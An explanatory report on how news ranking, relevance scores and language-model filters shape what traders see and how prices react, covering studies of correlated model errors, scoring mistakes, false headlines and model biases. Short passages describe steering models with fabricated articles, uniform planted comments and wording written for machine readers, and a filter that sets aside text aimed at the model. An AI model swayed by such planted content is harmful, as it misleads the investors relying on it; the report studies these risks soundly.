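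Traders who haven't read a story lose money, as a group, to those who have. Suppose the news is bad. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, goes on quoting the old price, and a fund that happens to be buying the share that day overpays. A seller who hasn't read the story gets a better price than the news justifies. But those who have read it are mostly selling, so those who haven't are mostly buying, and their losses outweigh their gains.

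Investors who don't trade during the delay lose nothing from it, since the price ends up about the same. A portfolio manager who holds shares for years may even benefit from a slow reaction, because they have more time to read the story and sell.

### What carries over to machine ranking

Fedyk's readers were professionals with an expensive terminal, and they could find the stories that weren't on the front page by scrolling or searching on the same system. Position still had a large effect on trading. A machine that ranks stories probably has a similar influence. If it places one of two equally important stories first, perhaps because of a tiny difference in score, prices may also reflect that story sooner.

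This could bias models trained on market reactions, such as the one behind RavenPack's news impact score, which covers the two hours after a headline. A front-page story has its full effect in that time and an equally important story elsewhere does not, so a model could learn that the front-page story mattered more. A model trained on raw clicks would have the same bias.

But the size of the effect may not carry over to AI-ranked lists. Editors chose the front-page stories, and everyone with the default screen saw the same ones. A list that differs from user to user would spread attention over more stories and should move any one price less. The study also compares fixed slots with a moving list, so it doesn't show how much attention a story loses by being fifth instead of first, which engineers need to know to correct click data for position. The data are from 2014 and 2015. Since then,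 more funds have bought software that processes every story, which should shorten the delay in price reactions, while summaries that show only three lines could lengthen it.

The comparison also doesn't show that a ranker can keep a price wrong permanently. Bloomberg's journalists wrote all the stories in it, editors had marked them as important, and most of the news was probably available elsewhere. The Slovak newspaper's report of a factory fire would have been in the "all other" group, which the comparison leaves out. It is unknown how long the carmaker's price would take to reflect such a report.

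### When many firms share a feed

The front page had such a strong effect partly because so many people looked at the same three slots. Fedyk puts the terminal's audience at over 300,000 finance professionals. If many firms use one vendor's ranking, or the same language model to read the news, they may likewise focus on the same stories and make the same errors.

Suppose ten funds own the carmaker's shares, and each has a filter that misses 10% of material documents. If the misses were independent, all ten funds would miss the same document in one case out of ten billion. If all ten use the same filter, they all miss one document in ten. If half use one vendor's filter and half use another's, and the two filters' misses are independent, all ten miss one document in a hundred.

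When all ten funds miss the report of the fire, none of them sells, and the price stays too high. When the carmaker later announces that it has stopped production, all ten find out at once and may try to sell at the same time, when there are few buyers. A false alarm or a wrong relevance score (the subject of the next section) could also lead all ten to trade in the wrong direction.

Shared attention also has benefits. Prices reflected front-page news within an hour because so many people read it at once. The danger comes from what a shared feed leaves out or gets wrong, and it is greater when different firms' tools make similar errors.

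### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A firm might try to avoid such errors by asking several language models and following the majority. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Bullish*, using daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, each made by a different company. The calls covered 24 large U.S.-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from 17 February to 24 November 2026. A call was right if the share price moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next 20 trading days.

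All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. In calm markets, 97.0% of these were unanimous Buys. When the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over the previous 20 trading days, the figure was 95.6%. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Zhang converts this into a number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 ÷ 2.92 = 1.03

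Taking the majority answer of three models was therefore about as accurate as asking one. On average, each model was right on 60.1% of these calls. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on 64.9% (3p² − 2p³, where p = 0.601), but it was right on 59.9%.

The correlation of 0.96 needs careful reading, because models that nearly always recommend Buy will all be right when the share rises and all be wrong when it falls, whatever their reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each model recommends Buy, was lower, at 0.64. The study also leaves out Hold recommendations, so a day with two Buys and a Hold does not count as disagreement. DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls over the whole period, 27.5% of its total, but few of them fell on the 189 occasions when all three models made a call. The three models probably disagreed more often than the headline figures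 suggest.

Even so, the models' shared lean towards buying could matter to a fund that treats agreement between them as confirmation. In calm markets their unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, but 53.2% of all the stock prices in the study rose. The sample is small and covers one market and one sell-off. The study tested trading calls, so it doesn't show whether the models would pick the same news stories.

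Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the true value explained, and compared what was left. If N models have an average correlation ρ in this remainder, and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Averaging could therefore remove only about half the variance, reducing it from 0.021 with one model to 0.010 with an unlimited number. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, although seven models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

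The researchers also simulated a market to see when this correlation does harm. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Real news is rarely so uniform, and the comments told the models to trade on the lower value, so this is close to a worst case. Still, the results suggest that whether a shared feed makes prices more or less accurate depends on whether the feed itself is accurate.

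Using a mix of models may not produce a stable variety of trades. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five traders from each of three small model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Adding explanation to a factual announcement of layoffs raised Mistral's share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4% and swung the balance of orders from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells. In a second event, a share issue, the wording again changed which models traded, but their responses offset each other and the balance barely moved. A vendor's summary also rewords the news, so it could affect which of its clients' models trade, even if all the facts are correct.

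Models that read the same feed can make the same mistake even if they never copy each other. Such correlated errors are different from herding, in which traders copy each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports mixed evidence on herding. It describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input.

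Evidence from real markets is scarce. In a 2026 paper cited by Zhang, Wang found that trading in companies with hard-to-read disclosures became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Growing reliance on the same models could explain this, but so could other changes in those years.

### What financial stability bodies have said

Regulators have warned about shared AI tools for several years. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 countries, said in a 2024 report that shared models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, according to Investment Executive. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman for supervision, said generative AI could lead to herding and more volatile markets, The National (2025) reported.

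In October 2025 the Board warned of herd-like behaviour if too many institutions used the same models and specialised hardware, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A-Team Insight reported that the Board advised supervisors to watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models and to record how many of a firm's AI systems come from outside providers. But the Board found that authorities were at an early stage in tracking these risks, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). In June 2026 it opened a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on how financial firms should adopt AI.

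On 16 November 2026, Barr, now a Fed governor, warned about traders who respond to new information with a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Two days later, the European Central Bank published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). The paper found that firms could face shared risks even if they used the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

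Most of these statements describe what could happen. They are good evidence that regulators take the risk seriously, but they don't show that shared tools have already moved a market. They also cover more than news filtering. For example, a failure at a cloud provider used by many banks would be a shared risk even if every bank read different news.

### Reasons to expect variety

Firms that share a tool may not see the same things, because personal settings such as those in Bloomberg's ASKB change what each user gets. Firms can also buy from rival vendors, and many combine a vendor's feed with their own research notes, client records and past trades. Even when a trader and a pension fund manager read the same story, the trader may sell within a minute while the manager does nothing.

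Under Zhang's formula, three tools with an error correlation of 0.5 amount to 1.5 effective voters, and three with a correlation of 0.2 amount to 2.1. Modest differences between tools therefore leave much of the overlap in their errors.

Personal settings can't recover a document that the vendor failed to collect or tagged wrongly, as might happen to the Slovak article. A rival vendor might have it, unless both buy their news from the same agencies or use similar models to tag it. Private data can be more independent, since a fund that talks to the carmaker's suppliers could hear about the fire without any news feed. But such contacts cover only a few companies, and the fund may depend on the same feed as everyone else for the rest of its portfolio.

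## How relevance judgements go wrong

Funds that buy the same vendor's scores share its errors. The software may link a story to the wrong company or treat an old story as new. Other errors start with the documents, because a false report can look highly relevant and companies can write their announcements to suit the scoring software.

### Wrong scores

The effect of a wrong score on a share price is hard to measure because the price also responds to the news itself. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, separated the two effects using RavenPack's own corrections. RavenPack launched its fast scoring service for the Dow Jones Newswire on 1 April 2009 and released new versions in 2011 and 2012, which changed how it identified companies and judged their relevance. It also ran each version on articles going back to 2004. The researchers could therefore compare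 the score traders had received for any article with the score from the improved software.

They sorted the articles by whether each score reached 90, the cut-off that RavenPack recommended to its clients.

| | Corrected score 90 or more | Corrected score below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders saw 90 or more | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| Traders saw less than 90 | Wrongly passed over | Rightly passed over |

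The two scores disagreed for 24,963 articles, about 3% of the sample, according to von Beschwitz and colleagues.

To measure speed, the researchers compared the rightly flagged articles with the wrongly passed-over ones. By the corrected score these were equally relevant, and share prices moved about as far after both over two minutes and over the whole day. If prices moved sooner after the flagged articles, the flag was the likely cause. The measure was

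speed = size of the price move in the first 5 seconds ÷ (that move + size of the move in the rest of the 2 minutes)

In five seconds, a program can trade on a score, but a person can't read an article and decide what to do. The share of the price move that happened in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher for flagged articles. That difference was 10% of the average share, which must therefore have been about 13%. More of the trading volume also fell in those five seconds. Stocks became more expensive to trade in that time, probably because market makers were protecting themselves against faster traders, so people who had never used RavenPack also faced higher trading costs.

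When programs trade on a bad score, the price can move and then reverse. Suppose a headline says that a bank is advising on a troubled merger, and the software scores the story as bad news about the bank. Programs sell the bank's shares within seconds. People who read the story see that the bank is only an adviser, and they buy. In the study, prices followed this pattern after wrongly flagged articles. They first moved about as far as they did after correctly flagged ones, began to reverse after roughly 30 seconds, and had lost most of the move after two minutes.

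The evidence is stronger for the initial extra price reaction than for the later reversal. Wrongly flagged articles affected prices more than correctly unflagged ones even before RavenPack's launch in April 2009, so the researchers could not compare those two groups and instead compared wrongly flagged articles from before and after the launch. After the launch, prices followed RavenPack's sentiment score significantly more closely in the first five seconds. The estimated reversal was about as large as this extra reaction but was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such articles. The published version of the study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

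The flag seems to have caused the faster reaction. Traders could not see the scores before April 2009, and for that period von Beschwitz and colleagues found no significant difference in reaction speed between articles that would later count as rightly flagged and those wrongly passed over.

The study can only count errors that RavenPack later fixed. If both versions gave a score of 95 to a headline about a company's charity run, the study treats the article as correctly flagged. The articles also came from a newswire that many professionals read, so many people could notice a mistake within a minute. A wrong score on a report from a small Slovak newspaper might last much longer, because few people would read the original.

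Traders also relied more on RavenPack's sentiment scores in industries where the scores had been more accurate. When past accuracy for an industry was one standard deviation higher, the scores' effect on prices in the first five seconds almost doubled. Relying more on an accurate signal is sensible, but it means that a rare error probably does the most damage in an industry where the scores have a good record.

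### Old news taken for new

On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes because of a Chicago Tribune story from December 2002. The story had correctly reported that United had filed for bankruptcy, but the airline had come out of bankruptcy in 2006.

The old story resurfaced when a link to it appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, which had the same owner as the Tribune. The owner later said a single visit during a quiet hour was enough to put it there. The page didn't show the original date, and Google's news software listed the story as new. The next day an employee of a small research firm found it while searching for bankruptcies and sent a summary to the Bloomberg terminal. It looked like a new report to traders, who trusted the terminal. Nasdaq halted trading,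 United denied the story, and the shares recovered most of their loss but still closed about 11% down.

A novelty score would not necessarily have helped. RavenPack's 2016 formula looks back 24 hours and its 2020 formula up to a year, so both would have treated a six-year-old bankruptcy as new. Software would have needed an archive going back at least six years, or a date in the text, to recognise that the bankruptcy was old.

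Share prices react less to old news than to fresh news, and tend to reverse part of the move over the following week. In *When can the market identify old news?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2023) tested finance professionals and found that they had difficulty recognising old information when an article combined it from several sources. In 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal, these recombined stories moved prices more than reprints did and were followed by larger reversals. The pattern held for good and bad news and for different levels of investor attention.

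Software can make the same mistake if it compares a new article with earlier articles one at a time. Suppose an article published on Thursday contains 20 facts about the carmaker, 10 from a story on Monday and 10 from another on Tuesday. A program treats an article as a repeat if at least 80% of its facts appear in a single earlier article. Thursday's article shares only 50% of its facts with each story, so the program labels it new, although it contains no new facts. Comparing it with both stories together would show an overlap of 100%.

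Comparing an article with all earlier stories has its own drawback, because the article can draw a new conclusion from old facts. For example, one story might report a fire at a wiring factory, and another might name that factory as a carmaker's only supplier. The first journalist to connect the two tells the carmaker's shareholders something important, but a filter that hides every recombination of old facts would hide that article.

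An earlier version of the study, Fedyk and Hodson (2019), found that investors' reactions to old news had declined over time, while their extra reaction to recombined stories had grown. One possible reason is that software is good at catching copies. Overviews written by language models may now add to the problem, since each one recombines earlier stories and carries today's date.

### False stories

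On 7 April 2025, the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value in ten minutes because of a false headline. President Trump had announced tariffs on many countries the week before, and share prices were falling. According to the headline, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

The timeline below draws on NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025), an NBC News reconstruction, and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

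| New York time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Fox News asks Hassett about a 90-day pause, and he answers that the president will decide | NPR |
| 10:08 | The ten-minute rise begins | Wealth Professional |
| 10:11 | The earliest post that reporters could find appears on X | NBC News |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange | NPR |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with over 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the headline | NPR |
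| 10:14 | CNBC, a business television channel, mentions the headline to explain the rise, and later shows it in a banner | NBC News |
| 10:18 | The index is worth $2.4 trillion more than at 10:08 | Wealth Professional |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the headline | NBC News |
| 10:41 | The index has lost $2.5 trillion since its peak, after a White House denial | Wealth Professional |

The index opened 4.7% down, was 3.4% up at its peak and closed 0.2% down. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) called the 8% swing, which took about half an hour, almost unprecedented.

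Nobody has established where the headline came from. The account that posted it at 10:11 had about 1,100 followers, according to NPR. Its owner later wrote that trading desks had been sending the headline round since 10:09, but offered NBC News no evidence of an earlier source. Prices began rising three minutes before the post, which could reflect either private messages between traders or an ordinary rebound that the headline then made much larger.

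Once prices had moved, the move became a reason to repeat the headline. CNBC mentioned it because its journalists were trying to explain why shares were rising. Reuters then based its report on CNBC's. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account, when asked for a source, answered "Reuters", according to Wealth Professional, but the account had posted the headline seven minutes before Reuters did. 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* reported that Benzinga, a financial news service, also carried the headline and later blamed posts on X.

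By 10:20 a program that counted sources would have found X, CNBC and Reuters carrying the same news, although Reuters had taken it from CNBC and CNBC had not confirmed it. Many filters use such counts. Bloomberg's Key News Themes, for example, orders groups of stories mainly by size. Counting works well when each outlet does its own reporting, but here every copy made the story look more important without adding evidence that it was true.

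The headline would also have deserved a high relevance score. It was new and concerned a policy that affected almost every large company, and a trader who ignored it would have missed an enormous move. Relevance and novelty scores measure how much a story would matter if it were true, not whether it is true. Checking this headline meant finding the Fox interview, which had ended more than an hour earlier. A person could have done that in a few minutes, but the rise lasted only ten minutes.

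It isn't clear how much of the buying came from software. NBC News noted that many investors use programs that search headlines for signals to buy or sell, but gave no estimate of their share, and the cheers on the trading floor suggest that people believed the headline too. Similarly, after a false tweet about an explosion at the White House set off a brief crash in April 2013, some commentators blamed trading programs and others blamed people, according to von Beschwitz and colleagues.

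Corrections pass through the same filters as the original reports. CNBC corrected its report on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story. But a denial repeats most of the words of the claim it denies, so software may treat it as another copy of that claim. Under RavenPack's 2016 formula, the eighth similar story within 24 hours gets a novelty score of about 13 out of 100. If the software treated the denial as part of the same event, a fund that kept only highly novel stories would have received the false headline and missed the correction.

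Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause that excluded China. A firm that judged its news filter by whether reported events eventually happened would have counted the false report as a success.

### Text written for the machine

Documents can also carry text meant to steer a model. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that one fabricated news article reversed 74% to 82% of the model forecasts that had opposed it. Companies can legally influence software by choosing their words with its methods in mind.

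*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this, used downloads of company filings by automated programs to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many sentiment programs adopted it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, compared with words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative.

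A sentiment score based on a published word list becomes less useful as companies learn the list. A filing may score as more positive than last year's because the business has improved or because the lawyers have replaced some words, and readers can't tell which from the score. Favourable wording doesn't always mislead software, though. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that news analytics affected the market most through press releases, because the analytics were particularly good at "seeing through" a company's positive spin.

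Language models don't depend on a word list, so companies now try to influence them through the order and prominence of what they say, mainly on earnings calls. A call begins with executives' prepared remarks, followed by analysts' questions. IR Impact, a trade publication for investor relations staff, warned in *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026) that AI summaries emphasise opening statements and compress nuance. Everything PR News' *Earnings Call Communications* tells companies to "script for summarization" and to publish the transcript within four hours.

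Much of this advice matches a 2026 study by Virgo PR, a public relations firm. Its managing director describes the study in Porter's *The CEO's First Sentence Is Now Worth More Than the Entire Investor Deck*. The firm asked four AI tools 22 standard questions about each S&P 100 company within 72 hours of its latest results, and traced each factual claim in the answers to its source.

| Main source of the answer | Share of answers |
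|---|---|
| Transcript of the earnings call | 61% |
| Quarterly report filed with the regulator | 22% |
| Press release | 11% |
| Analysts' notes | 6% |

Of the citations to the transcripts, 74% were to the chief executive's prepared remarks, mostly the first 90 seconds. Companies whose chief executive gave a clear main message in that time scored 18 points higher on the firm's 100-point index. Calls longer than 75 minutes scored 11 points lower for consistency between the tools.

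There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Virgo PR sells advice on how to write such openings, and Porter lists Jamie Dimon, who did not found JPMorgan, among founders who run their own companies. A company scores well on the index when the tools repeat its message, whether or not that message gives a fair picture of the business. Having a simple business may make it easier both to write a clear opening and to get consistent answers, so rewriting the opening might not raise the score. The tools were general chatbots of the kind private investors use, and a professional tool that searches the whole transcript could behave differently.

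Research with no stake in earnings calls finds a similar but much smaller lean towards openings. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared model-written summaries with different parts of the original text, with higher scores for closer matches. Average scores across models and text collections ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. In a collection of news texts, only 4.0% to 6.1% of summaries matched the beginning more closely than the middle by at least 5%. The lean may be stronger when a tool answers a question by citing a few passages, as in the Virgo PR study, than when it summarises a whole text.

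The order of documents affects a summary, as does the order of information within each one. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article that came first in the model's input. If a tool passes articles to the model in ranked order, the top article is the most likely to be included and also has the most influence on the summary.

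A lean towards the opening favours the company, because executives write the prepared remarks and can't fully control the questions. It may also hide the most useful material. A forecaster at FutureSearch found that language models were drawn to quotes from chief executives, vision statements and product launches in earnings releases, which rarely helped with forecasts. They left out duller items, such as a decline in one division behind healthy overall growth. The forecaster found differences of this kind between the headline figures and the detail in 34 of 50 companies. This is one person's experience, but it describes a loss that matters to an analyst. (A later section deals with what summaries omit.)

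### Leanings of language models

What a language model learned about a company in training can affect how it judges a new document about that company. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems of this kind in finance, including memorised facts about particular companies and different treatment of foreign companies.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had a GPT model judge whether headlines were good or bad news, first with the real company names and then with the names removed. For dates within the model's training data, trades based on the anonymous headlines did better, even though the names could have helped the model recall what happened to the shares. Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company had interfered with the model's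 judgement of the news, especially when the company was large.

A model's home country can also affect its judgements. Cao, Wang and Xiang (2025), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found that the American model ChatGPT made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies than the Chinese model DeepSeek did, probably because ChatGPT had less exposure to negative coverage that appears only in Chinese. A fund that relies on one model for companies worldwide could therefore be too optimistic about the places whose news the model has been least exposed to.

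Analysts' ratings are easier to test, because a researcher can change the rating and leave the rest of a report alone. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) did this with 8,868 analyst reports, each of which gave its rating in the first sentence. Nineteen language models gave their own rating of bullish, neutral or bearish after reading each of three versions of a report: the original, one without the first sentence, and one in which that sentence gave a false rating.

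On average across models, the models matched the false rating in 38% of cases. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, because a model may disagree with the analyst even when the report contains no false rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst in over 80% of cases when the report contained no rating, so its ordinary disagreements could explain matches in fewer than 20% of cases. It matched the false rating in 34%, so the false rating probably caused at least 14 percentage points of those matches. Mistral-7B, a small model, matched the false rating most often, in 60% of cases. Gemma-7B matched it least often, in 11%, which its ordinary disagreements with analysts could explain.

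Copying analysts is more of a problem when they are often wrong, and in this sample their ratings matched the later performance of the shares only 33% of the time, about what guessing among three ratings would give. The ratings were also heavily optimistic, with 6,410 bullish and 26 bearish. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed when the rating was removed, rising from 33.0% to 33.6%. A fund risks counting the analyst and the model as two opinions when the model has partly repeated the analyst.

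All these tests gave a model a document to judge, and none asked it to choose which documents a person should see. Asaad and colleagues came closer by separating the choice of passages from their interpretation. They used 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large U.S. companies and gave twelve models different investor roles, such as short seller (someone who profits when a share price falls) or long-term investor. Each model had to score the evidence neutrally, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and this score was supposed to be the same in every role.

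The role changed the supposedly neutral score by an average of 0.20 across the four roles with the strongest effects. In that test, the role also influenced which eight passages the search picked from the report, so a short seller and a long-term investor might have been judging different text. When the researchers gave every role the same eight passages, an average of 69% of the effect remained, ranging from 44% to 89% across models. Most of the effect therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence, and roughly a third came from which passages the search selected.

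This matters for tools such as Bloomberg's ASKB, which can store a user's role and preferences. Keeping those preferences separate from the model's own instructions seems to help. When the researchers described the user as someone worried about losses, instead of telling the model to act as a short seller, the effect on the neutral score fell by 73% in the typical model. Some of the effect remained, so two colleagues with different profiles could still get different readings of the same filing.

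That study tested selection among passages of one report, so it is weak evidence of how a model would choose between thousands of news stories. But some products already use language models for that, including one described by Kargarzadeh and colleagues, which drops articles that a model rates as unimportant. Judging whether news about a company is important is similar to judging whether it is good or bad, so the same biases could well affect judgements of importance. A firm can test its own filter by swapping the company names in a few hundred articles and counting how often the decision to keep or drop an article changes.

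## How alerts are triggered, and how missed documents are found

An alert system stores many queries and compares each new document with all of them, whereas an ordinary search compares one query with many documents. *Real-time full-text search with Luwak and Samza* (Woodward and Kleppmann, 2015) gives the example of companies that want to know whenever a news feed mentions them.

On the Bloomberg terminal, a user can save a search and turn it into an alert. Delivery options include a pop-up window, a sound, a message and a phone notification, according to an Ohio University guide (2024). The system also monitors live, unsaved searches for new matches. As a result, it has more alert subscriptions than saved alerts, Bloomberg engineer Katerina Domenikou said in an interview for QCon New York's *Closer to the Wire*.

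### Matching one story against millions of queries

The matching has to be very fast. An abstract for a talk by Bloomberg's Daniel Collins, posted on the events site Gary's Guide, mentions millions of stored queries, hundreds of new stories a second at peak times and a limit of 100 milliseconds. At 200 stories a second, checking each story against two million queries would take 400 million comparisons a second. Aiyengar writes in *Building the News Search Engine* that some queries are over 20,000 characters long and others list thousands of companies. Bloomberg's engineers spent two weeks on a prototype that checked every query in turn, which worked but was far too slow to use.

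Domenikou's slides for *Closer to the Wire* (2018) outline how the finished system rules out most queries before testing any of them in full. The system files each stored query under words that a matching story must contain. If a query requires two words, the system can file it under just one, because a story without that word can't match. The rarer word is the better choice because it rules out more stories. If a query accepts either of two words, the system has to file it under both.

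Suppose an English-language report of the Slovak factory fire arrives, and the system holds four queries:

| Stored query | Filed under | Is that word in the story? | Result of full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia AND fire | Slovakia | Yes | Match, so the user gets an alert |
| Slovakia AND election | Slovakia | Yes | No match |
| factory AND recall | recall | No | Not tested |
| wiring OR semiconductor | wiring, semiconductor | Yes (wiring) | Match, so the user gets an alert |

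The system looks up the story's words in this index, finds three candidate queries and tests only those. When there are millions of stored queries, this step rules out most of them. Bloomberg also splits the stored queries across machines.

Stored queries are as literal as any other search. Aiyengar's sample query looks for "Donald Trump" within five words of a word beginning with "great", near the top of a story. The story must also be tagged for Mexico or North Korea, not be tagged as odd news, and come from Bloomberg or Twitter. A story that refers only to "the president" would not trigger the alert. Someone running an ordinary search might notice that there are few results and try other words, but a user waiting for an alert has no results to look at.

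### Alerts based on scores

A stored query can also depend on a score. According to Aiyengar, a Bloomberg story can have up to a few hundred tags, each with a relevance score from a classifier, and searches can filter by that score. A portfolio manager could ask for alerts only when the carmaker's tag scores above a certain threshold.

Classifiers can also recognise kinds of news that are hard to describe in keywords. *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News* (2025), a Bloomberg project, labelled the risks to companies in 666 news articles and tested several models on them. An alert based on such a model could respond to a fire at a supplier even if the user had not listed the word "fire".

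Some newer systems ask a language model to judge each article. The trading system in *Track or Follow?* (2026) keeps an item only if its relevance and novelty scores both reach 0.5. It sets aside items that contain instructions aimed at the model, and gives promotional items a quarter of the normal weight. Requiring both scores reduces false alarms, but it also excludes an item with a relevance of 0.95 and a novelty of 0.45.

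*Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested how well language models do this job. Professional analysts invented 82 news events about companies in the semiconductor supply chain. Each invented article went to 14 AI agents along with five real recent articles and two older company documents. The agents could search the web and had to judge whether each item was new, how important it was, and whether it was good or bad for the company. The best agent, GPT-5.5, matched the analysts on all three questions for 52.4% of the invented events.

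The agents differed much more in how often they raised false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 1.2% of the surrounding real articles as new and important, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 44.9%. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents a day, of which 50 are material, those rates would produce about 120 and nearly 4,500 false alarms a day. Nobody had labelled the real articles individually, so some of these flags may have been correct. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the invented events but flagged 34.9% and 7.1% of the real articles, so a buyer needs to test for false alarms separately.

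The agents also missed small changes in wording. In one invented article, a company changed its profit margin target from "around 20%" to "up to 20%". The analysts considered this important bad news, because the target had become a ceiling. Eleven of the 14 agents marked the article as containing nothing new, so a majority vote would have missed the change. None of the agents got all three answers right. The test dates from July 2026, so later models may do better.

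Cost also affects which model a firm can use as a filter. Harris found that GPT-5.5 cost $76 to process all 656 items, excluding search charges. At that rate, processing 10,000 documents a day would cost about $1,160 daily. DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost about $15 for the same volume, but it fully matched the analysts on only 34.1% of events and flagged 26.7% of the real articles.

### Grouping duplicates

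Grouping similar stories lets a system send one alert about an event instead of forty. *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (2013) describes a news monitoring service built by the European Commission's research centre. The service compares its current groups of articles with those from the previous round. It emails subscribers when a large new group appears or an existing one grows quickly. To detect this, it counts the articles and different sources from the last 30 minutes and compares these counts with those for longer periods.

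Like Key News Themes, the service would miss a report that appears in only one regional paper. *Track or Follow?* relies less on volume. It counts a syndicated story once, and each confirmation adds less to the score than the one before.

Grouping can also hide later developments. Suppose the first article about the factory reports a small fire, and the fifth reports that the factory will stay closed for six months. A system that sends one alert per group would send the first article and hold back the more important fifth. It could send a second alert when an article adds enough new facts, but that would require another threshold.

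### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a document is material, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed document. An alert is a mistake if the document is immaterial, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent is a mistake if the document is material, and has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is worth sending when

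(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm wastes a minute of an analyst's time, worth $2, and a missed document costs $2,000 on average. The system should then send an alert whenever the chance that the document matters is above 2 ÷ 2,002, or about one in a thousand.

The 0.1% cut-off is lower than most people would expect. In the 10,000-document example, 0.5% of documents are material, so even a document picked at random has a probability of being material that is above the cut-off. Without a filter, it would be cheaper to read everything, for about $20,000 a day, than to read nothing and lose $100,000. A filter saves money by identifying documents with less than a 0.1% chance of being material.

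The formula works only if the probabilities are reliable. Of the documents that the model gives a 1% chance of being material, about one in a hundred should be. Many scores, including RavenPack's relevance scores, are not probabilities. Checking probabilities near 0.1% is also slow, because only about one in a thousand such documents should be material.

The harm from missing a document depends on the user and the type of document. A missed sanctions listing may harm a compliance team far more than a missed product launch harms a trader. SteelEye's *FCA Market Watch 69* quotes the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) making a similar point about software that monitors trading. A firm that uses one threshold for every financial instrument may set it wrongly for some, or get too many alerts because it has set the threshold for the most sensitive instrument.

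### When nobody can read all the alerts

The formula assumes that someone reads every alert. The filter in the example sends about 543 alerts a day and has 90% recall. A stricter filter might have only 70% recall but wrongly flag 0.5% of immaterial documents instead of 5%.

| | Wide filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | about 543 | about 85 |
| Material documents flagged | 45 | 35 |
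| Material documents missed | 5 | 15 |
| Cost of errors if someone reads every alert | about $11,000 | about $30,100 |
| Material documents found in 90 minutes of reading | 7 or 8 | 35 |

If an analyst reads every alert, the wide filter is much better, because missing ten more documents does far more harm than 450 extra false alarms. But at a minute per alert, reading all the wide filter's alerts takes nine hours. If the analyst has 90 minutes and reads the alerts in the order they arrive, they will read about 90 and find seven or eight material documents. With the strict filter, they can finish the list and find 35. They would need about seven hours to find as many with the wide filter.

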